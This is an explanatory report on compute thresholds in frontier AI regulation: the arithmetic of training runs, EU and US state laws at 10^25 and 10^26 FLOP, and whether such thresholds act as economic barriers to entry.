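# Compute Thresholds as Barriers to Entry for Frontier AI Training Runs

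## What a frontier training run needs

A frontier training run is a planned computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model meant to match or exceed the most capable models of its time. It uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can begin one. Governments have started to write rules based on the size of these runs. Each sets a compute (computing power) threshold, which is the amount of computation or hardware at which a legal duty, permit requirement or prohibition begins to apply. Such a rule may also act as a barrier to entry, which is a cost or restriction that newcomers must bear and that established developers do not face or have already borne. Whether it does depends partly on what a run consists of, how large the largest runs are, and how much other computing goes on around them.

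### The stages of training

Today's leading models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections. The model processes a batch of data, and the training program measures how far the output fell from the target and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development. The amount of computation depends on factors including the size of the network, the volume of data and the number of times the developer reuses that data. After training, many copies of the finished model are deployed to answer requests. This is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

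Pretraining is the first stage and usually the longest. A language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Post-training starts with some fine-tuning on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

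In RL, the model has to generate each attempt before it can be scored, so much of the work is inference, which uses less of a chip's capacity than pretraining does. Outsiders have little evidence for estimating these rates, but *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's top speed. For RL, it gives 5 to 20 percent in the body and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

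A developer also can't enlarge the RL stage at will. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, scaling up post-training takes a great deal of testing, particularly on large new models, and high-quality data that people need time to design and collect. Epoch argues that competition left OpenAI short of time, so it did the extra post-training for GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. As a result, GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it is the newer and better model.

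During training, the system regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and whatever else the training program needs to resume from the same point. Checkpoints exist mainly because hardware breaks. A run that crashes loses only the work done since its last checkpoint. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, list saving and restoring checkpoints among the basic methods that keep Google's long jobs going after a failure. Developers can also use a checkpoint to resume a run they stopped on purpose.

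### Why the chips must form a cluster

A hundred thousand chips can train a frontier model only if they work together, because each update to the weights depends on results from all of them. Usually, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different shares of the same batch. Each group calculates updates from its share, and the groups average them over a network. Every copy applies the averaged update before the next batch begins, so the other groups must wait for the slowest one. Models too large for one chip's memory must also be split across several chips, which adds network traffic.

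Google's Ironwood, an AI chip from 2025, illustrates the engineering involved. According to Jouppi and colleagues, each chip reads its own memory at 7,300 gigabytes a second but exchanges data with its neighbours over six links of 100 gigabytes a second each. Google joins 9,216 of these chips and 2,304 host computers into a pod. If each host worked 99.9 percent of the time and failures were independent, all 2,304 would be working at once only about a tenth of the time. Google therefore uses optical switches to route around a broken block of 64 chips and connect a spare block in its place.

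Chips in a cluster usually sit close together because communication over distance takes time, but they do not have to. Sastry and colleagues use "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system, even if its parts are scattered. Google has since trained a leading model, Gemini 2.5, on several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. Jouppi and colleagues report 93 percent "goodput" for Gemini 2.5, meaning the rate of useful progress after subtracting time lost to errors and recovery. A similar measure for Gemini 1.0, at a smaller scale, was 97 percent. A limit on the size of a single site therefore restricts the size of a run less than it might appear to.

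### The arithmetic of a run

The unit for the total computation of a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate per second. Four quantities give the total:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds

An illustrative run might use 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds. If each chip has a top speed of 2×10^15 FLOP/s, the chips together could reach 2×10^20 FLOP/s. At 40 percent of that speed, the run would perform 8×10^19 FLOP each second, or about 6×10^26 FLOP in total.

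The chip in this example has a realistic speed. Ironwood reaches 2.3×10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and an Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a standard of comparison, reaches about half the example's speed. Ironwood runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so a chip's speed means little without the number format.

Chips and time are interchangeable in the formula, so the same run would take 180 days with 50,000 chips and close to 25,000 years with one. A single Ironwood pod, at 40 percent of its 16-bit speed, would need about 28 months. Outsiders know least about the share of peak speed achieved, which has a large effect on total compute. At 25 percent, within the range Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, the original run's chips would produce only about 4×10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

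Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run by dividing its total FLOP by the FLOP one chip actually achieves in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. The example run needs 216 million chip-hours, which would cost between $320 million and $650 million at their assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They chose that price range with an older, slower Nvidia chip in mind, so this hardware would probably cost more.

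### How large, how long and how expensive

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run as of September 2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold.

Epoch AI separately estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and $490 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take about 102 days to supply that many chip-hours. The electricity use averages nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. Epoch estimated the cost in two ways, from rental prices and from the depreciation of purchased chips plus power, and both gave the same median.

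These numbers are rough, and they rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch stresses are often vague. The formula can be used to check them against each other. If 246 million H100-hours produced 5×10^26 FLOP, the chips achieved about 57 percent of their 16-bit speed. That is well above what Denain and Wu assume, though their assumption is for a chip with slower memory and connections. Part of the run may have used 8-bit arithmetic, or one of the estimates may be off. The order of magnitude is probably right, but it would be unwise to rely on the numbers for more precision than that.

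The $490 million is also only the price of the hours used, and someone has to build the cluster first. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of the largest AI data centres, has a capital cost of $35 billion for computing power equal to roughly 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the computing power of one H100. On the same basis, the 100,000 faster chips in the example would cost about $10 billion to install. A developer can rent instead of paying that sum upfront, but only if a provider has already built such a cluster.

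Cost has risen more slowly than computation because each operation has become cheaper. In an older study of 45 frontier models, Epoch AI found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 each year.

Runs have also become longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in computation since 2018. Run length can't keep growing indefinitely, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will soon be out of date.

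Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and must decide how long beforehand to start training. Starting earlier gives more computing time, but starting later allows the developer to use better methods, which Epoch estimates improve threefold a year, and better hardware for the money, which improves 1.35-fold. Together, these improvements make the same budget go about four times as far with each year of waiting. For a run of L years, the useful computation is then proportional to L × 4.05^(−L), which is largest when L = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years. This matches Epoch's median of 8.6 months, though uncertainty in the growth rates means the best length could be anywhere from 6 to 14 months.

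On current trends, Epoch expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want to keep up the pace of growth will have to use more chips at once. The model assumes smooth progress, and its optimal run length would be longer if algorithms or chips began to improve more slowly.

The figures above cover models up to 2025. The leading developers of 2026 publish neither their models' weights nor the details of training, so outsiders can only guess at the computation behind that year's frontier models. One informal public estimate is 1.3×10^27 FLOP, assuming three months of pretraining on about 200,000 H100s or a cluster of similar power. The ten most recent entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November 2026, include no figure for any of these models. If the fivefold trend had continued from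 Grok 4, the largest runs of mid-2026 would have used around 2.5×10^27 FLOP. This figure is extrapolated from one uncertain point, and the example of GPT-5 is a reason for caution.

### Experiments, final runs and inference

The estimates above cover only the final run, meaning the pretraining and post-training of the released model. Developers use a great deal of compute beforehand to test ideas on small versions of the model, generate artificial data, and prepare for the final run with what Epoch AI calls "derisking runs". They do this because a mistake in a long pretraining run is expensive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who said that developers want to be sure they have the algorithm right before they commit a large amount of compute to it.

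For a long time, the only estimate of how developers divide this spending was for OpenAI in 2024. Then two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development (R&D) compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared those disclosures with the estimated cost of the models each company released.

| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share that went to final runs |
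|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These estimates are very uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12 percent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes spending on experiments for those models. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns. The percentages also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final run's share of operations is probably higher than its share of spending. Still, three companies of very different sizes, in two countries, all spent most of their R&D compute budgets on work other than the final run.

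If most of the cost of developing a frontier model lies in finding out what works, newcomers who can learn that from the leaders should avoid much of the cost and reach a similar model for a fraction of the price. They would then put a larger share of their compute into final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Denain and Wu regard the evidence as inconclusive, which seems fair with three data points.

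Inference takes another large part of the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split about evenly between R&D and inference. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at most 27 percent of it on serving paying customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource and does not publish the split between training and research, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that sum paid for final runs. This spending is still rising quickly. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

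A final training run therefore uses a fairly small share of a leading developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under a million and xAI (now SpaceXAI) 615,000. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, equal to about six days of OpenAI's total capacity. The run would have taken OpenAI longer than that, because about half its compute was busy with inference and no single run could have used all the rest efficiently. Still, an established developer can fit a run of that size in among its other work, while a newcomer would have to find a cluster of 100,000 chips.

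### Limits on starting and orders to stop

Governments take an interest in computing hardware because it is easier to control than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that large numbers of them are hard to hide, that a seller or a state can deny them to a particular user, that their computing power is easy to measure, and that few companies can make them. Their paper discusses measures such as reports on large training runs, a chip registry, and technical limits on how many chips can connect to each other.

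Controls on frontier training come in two kinds. An entry limit determines who can begin a run. It may be a law, such as a licence requirement, an export ban or a compute cap (a threshold above which training is forbidden), or a shortage of chips, memory or electricity that no government intended. A stop order is a decision by a government or the developer to halt or pause a run already under way, so it can apply only to a developer who has obtained the chips. In the formula, a shortage or an export ban reduces the number of chips a developer can gather or the speed of each one, a compute cap limits the total, and a stop order reduces the number of seconds the chips run.

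## What the term "compute threshold" covers

Writers on AI policy use "compute threshold" for four different things: the amount of training computation at which legal duties begin, the maximum amount any training run may use, a limit on hardware, and the minimum amount of computation needed to reach the frontier. The last is a fact about the technology rather than a rule.

Compute thresholds in law are usually duty thresholds. A developer whose training run exceeds a stated number of FLOP must notify an authority, publish documents or test the model, but may still train it. Some proposals for international treaties contain a compute cap, which would forbid any run above a stated number of FLOP, but none of the laws described below does.

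A hardware limit applies to equipment and is usually set as a rate, in FLOP/s, rather than a total. It can cover a single chip, as in US export controls on China, or a whole cluster. A slow cluster can reach any total if it runs long enough, so a hardware limit caps the size of a run only because very long runs aren't worthwhile. If a government banned clusters with a top speed above 10^20 FLOP/s, the largest sensible run would be about 9×10^26 FLOP, provided developers could not link several clusters. This assumes the cluster runs at 40 percent of its top speed for 8.6 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the best run length.

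The practical minimum is the least compute a developer needs to produce a frontier model with current methods. If the largest runs of mid-2026 did use 2.5×10^27 FLOP, as the trend suggests, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would need about a year to match them. Its owner could comply with every law and still finish too late for the model to be at the frontier. Better methods lower the minimum. GPT-5, for example, surpassed GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

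Only a cap or a hardware limit can block a training run outright. A duty threshold adds work and expense. Legal means can't get a developer past the practical minimum, but more chips or better methods can.

### The European Union's line at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities. The law currently presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, regardless of the developer's revenue. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must amend the figure when technical progress makes that necessary.

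According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that the model will meet it. The provider can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The article does not require the provider to wait for an answer before training the model.

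Besides notification, the Act requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

The Commission also uses a much lower figure to decide what counts as a general-purpose model. Its *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the criterion as more than 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language or turn text into images or other media. Providers of these models have transparency and documentation duties, which are lighter than those for models with systemic risk. A model that exceeds 10^23 FLOP but does only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, does not count.

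A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of a new one. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the guidelines by the law firm Orrick, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. For a model trained with 6×10^26 FLOP, a third is 2×10^26, which is a very large run in itself and far more compute than customers use for ordinary fine-tuning.

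The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, as EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* reports. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July, left the 10^25 figure in place. As of December 2026, the rule is therefore in force and enforceable, though older models are still in their transition period.

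### Executive Order 14110 and its cluster figure

The usual figure in the United States is ten times higher, at 10^26. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, the order contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere.

Heim and Koessler write that companies had to tell the federal government about ongoing or planned work on models above 10^26 operations. Companies also had to explain how they protected the models' weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

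The order set a separate threshold for clusters. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes it as a reporting duty for a single data centre with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations.

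The example's 100,000 chips have a combined top speed of 2×10^20 FLOP/s, twice the reporting threshold for clusters. Because the rule measured hardware, their owner would have had to report them before training anything, and even if the chips only answered customers' requests. The rule required only reporting, so it did not forbid anyone from building or using such a cluster.

Harned points out that developers might avoid a threshold that applies to single data centres by spreading a training run over several sites. Google has since trained Gemini 2.5 across several sites. President Trump revoked the order, including both of its thresholds, when he took office in January 2025.

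### Three state laws at 10^26

California, New York and Illinois then wrote the 10^26 figure into state law, starting with California's SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor had vetoed in 2024. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

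*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in full in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is a broad model adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

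All frontier developers must publish a short transparency report by the time they release a new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a plan for managing these risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

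New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The original version applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment introduced California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by a factor of ten, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

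Under the original test, a single training run costing more than $100 million could bring a new company with plenty of investors but no sales within the main part of the law. The company has only the lighter duties under the revenue test, however large the run, until the calendar year after its revenues pass $500 million. This doesn't help a subsidiary of a large company, because the test also counts affiliates' revenues.

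Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, as ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026) reports. The law requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states requires one.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
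|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for "large" developers | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Filing that large developers need before they develop a frontier model | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
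| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed; filing duty starts 1 January 2027, risk plans and audits in 2028 |

The disclosure statement is the closest thing to a permit in these laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current statement and paid its share of the law's administrative costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) contains nearly the same rule.

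A large developer must therefore file a statement before it starts, but the requirement is slight. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and neither law requires officials to judge the planned run or lets them refuse a complete filing. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, on top of any unpaid share of costs and any other penalties under the act. By comparison, renting the 100,000 chips in the example would cost between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a day at the prices used earlier. These laws apply only to work done at least partly in the state, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited universities.

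### Planned and accumulated compute

If a law based on total FLOP counted only the operations already performed, its duties would begin partway through a run, because the total starts at zero. At 8×10^19 FLOP a second, the example 90-day run passes the EU's 10^23 criterion after about 21 minutes, 10^25 after about 1.4 days and 10^26 after about 14.5 days. To apply from the start, a law has to count planned compute.

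The AI Act does take planned compute into account. The two-week notification deadline runs from when a model crosses 10^25 or from when its provider knows that it will. Large runs take considerable planning, and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to the Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The developer in the example, having reserved 100,000 chips for 90 days, would therefore find it hard to justify waiting until day 15 to notify. Once a model qualifies as general-purpose, its provider's duties also apply from the start of pretraining, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

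California and New York address the problem by defining a frontier developer to include a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. Illinois's law omits those words and covers anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The developer in the example might argue that no frontier model exists until day 14.5. That argument could easily fail, because the word "initiates" suggests that legislators meant to cover the start of training as well.

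Plans can also change. A developer might finish pretraining at 8×10^25 FLOP with no intention of going further, then add enough reinforcement learning months later to cross 10^26. A threshold would cover this run only if it counted accumulated compute. California's law requires a state department to review the definitions every year from 2027 and to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

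When a model crosses the threshold also depends on which operations count. The three state laws include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. One of the AI Act's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, also includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. On a plain reading, the state definitions leave out separate experiments on small models, so a company could use far more than 10^26 operations on research without training a frontier model.

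Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should count only pretraining. Their reasons are that the research linking compute to performance is about pretraining, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the compute used (14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model), and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that repeated measurement is impractical. The 1 percent figure is from 2024 and is probably out of date. Counting only pretraining would miss the compute used in the extra post-training of a model like GPT-5.

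There is no standard way to measure training compute either. Heim and Koessler think this matters little, because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, which soon makes small differences in method negligible. The example supports their view. If the chips achieved 25 percent of their top speed instead of 40, the run would pass 10^26 on day 23 and still finish far above the threshold. But for a developer aiming to stop just short of 10^26, the choice of method could decide whether the law applies.

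### Models and developers above the lines

Little has been published about recent training runs, so any count of models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP is partly guesswork. In early 2025 the European Commission said the models with systemic risk came from "a handful of companies", but that this might change. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. That list won't be an exact count of runs above 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can add models below that threshold and accept arguments for leaving out models above it.

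Cost gives a rough idea of who can cross each threshold. At the estimated cost per FLOP of training Grok 4, 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million and 10^26 about $100 million. Harned quotes similar estimates from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who put the two figures at $7 million to $10 million and $70 million to $100 million.

The five largest American developers can all easily cross both the EU and American compute thresholds, but companies with budgets many times smaller can also cross the EU's. The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax each spent around $30 million on all their final runs in the year covered by their disclosures, which would buy roughly 3×10^25 FLOP at Grok 4's price per FLOP. Either company could have trained a model above the EU's threshold, but probably neither came close to the American one. xAI had the smallest stock of chips among the five American developers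 at the end of 2025, but it could still perform 10^26 FLOP in about five days if all its chips worked on one run at 40 percent of their top speed.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP were close to the frontier for only a short time. At fivefold growth a year, the training compute of the largest runs goes from the first to the second in about 17 months. Grok 4's training compute was already 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one.

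### Compute as a stand-in for risk

Legislators care about how dangerous a model is but can't measure that directly, and FLOP are a convenient substitute. Heim and Koessler defend the substitute by linking training compute to risk. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to experiments, show that a model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute grows, and fewer errors usually mean more capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People will also rely on it more, which makes its failures more serious.

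*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that compute predicts a model's errors far more smoothly than it predicts particular abilities. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored almost nothing on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, and then scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. The paper argues that nearly correct answers are useless in many real tasks, so the jump matters whatever the explanation. If dangerous abilities can arrive this suddenly, no particular FLOP figure marks where danger begins, but there is good reason to examine the largest models closely.

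The practical case for compute thresholds is stronger. A developer can estimate a run's compute before training and calculate it easily afterwards, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold also spares universities and small companies. Tests of a model's abilities would track risk better, but developers can't test a model before it exists or know how many users it will have before its release. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, which can then determine what precautions each model needs.

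Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, objected in a 2024 paper that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Plenty of evidence supports her. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, after about two and a half years a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to match the abilities of a 10^26 FLOP model. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If such an improvement adds only 1 percent to the FLOP count, a threshold will barely account for it.

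Harned describes other ways in which a model's own compute can be a poor guide to capability. Researchers combined six openly available models and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on one automated test, although each of the six had used less than 10^26 FLOP. One test is weak evidence, but a law that applies a compute threshold to each model separately has no obvious way to treat such a combination. A developer could also train a large model, keep it out of the EU, and use its outputs to train a smaller one below 10^25 FLOP, a technique known as distillation. The Commission could still designate the smaller model because of its abilities, so this would not be a reliable way around the AI Act.

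In their reply, Heim and Koessler agree that some models trained with little compute are dangerous and some trained with a lot are harmless, and that the threshold needs regular review. It might have to go down as algorithms improve, or up if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk. But they say Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. A filter can be crude if something more precise follows it, and they think Executive Order 14110 and the AI Act mostly used compute this way.

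The reply is convincing for duty thresholds. The AI Act lets a provider contest the presumption and lets the Commission designate a model below the FLOP threshold. The New York and Illinois acts have no such procedure, but covering a harmless model mainly creates paperwork. The reply is less convincing for a compute cap or a ban on large clusters, which applies on the number alone, with no closer study afterward. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary measures based on compute if regulators can later remove those that prove unnecessary, but they advise against letting compute alone determine which safeguards a model finally needs, as a cap without exceptions would.

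## When a compute requirement is a barrier to entry, and whom it protects

A newcomer that wants to train a frontier model needs access to a cluster that costs billions of dollars, whatever the law says. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether to call such a cost a barrier to entry. The question matters most in competition law. A company with a large market share can't overcharge for long if rivals can easily start selling the same product. Authorities therefore typically have no grounds to act against it unless something keeps those rivals out, as *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) explains.

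### Rival definitions

In 1956 the economist Joe Bain defined a barrier to entry as an advantage that lets established firms keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new ones. He found that profits were higher in industries with large economies of scale and heavy capital requirements, and he counted both as barriers. In a 1968 book, George Stigler instead defined a barrier as a cost that new firms must bear but established firms do not. Under his definition, an expensive factory is not a barrier if every firm in the industry had to buy one. A definition that also counts costs established firms have already borne is wider than Stigler's and closer to Bain's.

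American courts have used both definitions of a barrier to entry. McAfee and Mialon describe a 1984 case against the telephone company AT&T in which the court treated the need for a large capital investment as an important barrier. Two years later, another court applied Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

In *What is a barrier to entry?* (2004), McAfee, Mialon and Michael Williams gave the two ideas separate names. An "economic" barrier, following Stigler, is a cost that newcomers face and incumbents never did. An "antitrust" barrier is any cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than if the same firms had entered immediately at the same cost. They also distinguish primary barriers, which can keep firms out by themselves, from ancillary barriers, which only strengthen others.

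The classification matters most for sunk costs, meaning money a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. McAfee and Mialon say these are generally not economic barriers, because incumbents paid them too. But a firm that is unsure whether a market will be profitable can learn more by waiting, and it loses that option once it commits the money. Sunk costs and uncertainty can therefore delay entry when combined, which makes the combination an antitrust barrier even though neither would be one alone.

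### Why the newcomer's own cost matters most

*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show how Stigler's definition goes wrong when used to predict entry. One established firm faces many potential entrants. Customers buy Q = 1 − P units at price P, and each unit costs nothing to produce. Each entrant must first pay a sum F, which it can't recover. The firms then choose how much to produce, each taking the others' output as given.

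If N newcomers enter, the price settles at 1/(N+2) and each firm sells the same amount, so each earns 1/(N+2)² before subtracting its entry cost. All N can therefore make a profit only if

F < 1/(N+2)²

The incumbent earns 1/4 on its own, while a single newcomer would earn 1/9, or about 0.111. An entry cost of 0.12 therefore keeps newcomers out, even if the incumbent once paid the same amount and has since earned it back twice over. Stigler would not call this equal cost a barrier. At an entry cost of 0.10, one newcomer enters and the price falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The incumbent's own payment doesn't affect entry in either case, because it is already spent.

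Frontier AI has several established developers with different products, so these figures don't describe it. The same reasoning still applies. A newcomer compares what it must spend with what it can expect to earn against competitors, regardless of what the incumbents have already spent.

Entry can make society as a whole worse off. Each newcomer in the model spends F again and takes some of its sales from other firms. When F is just under 1/9, one rival's entry lowers the price but reduces total welfare (customers' gains plus firms' profits) from 0.375 to about 0.333. Schmalensee measures barriers by the newcomer's cost because US competition policy aims to protect customers. Someone worried about several companies each spending $490 million on nearly identical training runs might prefer a different measure.

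### Three cases

The definitions give different answers for the kinds of requirement that a frontier developer might face.

| | Bain | Stigler | Antitrust barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip price that everyone pays | Yes, if it keeps out enough rivals for prices to stay high | No | Yes, if it delays entry |
| A multi-year supply contract that only incumbents hold | Yes, if rivals can't find enough supply elsewhere | Yes, if newcomers must pay more for the same chips | Yes, if newcomers have to wait for chips |
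| A licence that exempts existing models | Only if the licence keeps out enough rivals | Yes, however small the cost | Only if getting the licence takes time or its cost makes firms wait |

The chip price is the clearest point of disagreement. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example costs about $10 billion, which on Stigler's view is the price of being in the business. In practice, incumbents may have paid less. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the hourly price of renting a graphics processor rose by about 30 percent between the start of 2026 and late May, so a developer with an older fixed-price contract could be paying well below the current rate.

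Even that may not count as a lower cost, because a company that uses its own chips gives up the income it could earn by renting them out at today's price. xAI, for example, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic instead. Much of the $10 billion is also recoverable, at least while demand is strong, because a cluster can be rented out or sold, but the computation used in a failed training run can't be recovered.

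A supply contract is harder to judge from outside. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a newcomer could sign the same contract on the same terms, the contract would not be a barrier under Stigler's definition. If the supplier has already promised all its capacity, the newcomer must pay more elsewhere or wait for new data centres, and the contract could then be a barrier under all three definitions.

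A licence that costs newcomers $1,000 and exempts existing models is a barrier by Stigler's definition, but not by Bain's, since it wouldn't protect anyone's profits. This reverses the earlier result. The exemption also loses its value over time, because an incumbent's next model would need a licence too, and better models soon replace those at the frontier. The EU's transition period for older models works similarly, though it delays duties and involves no licence.

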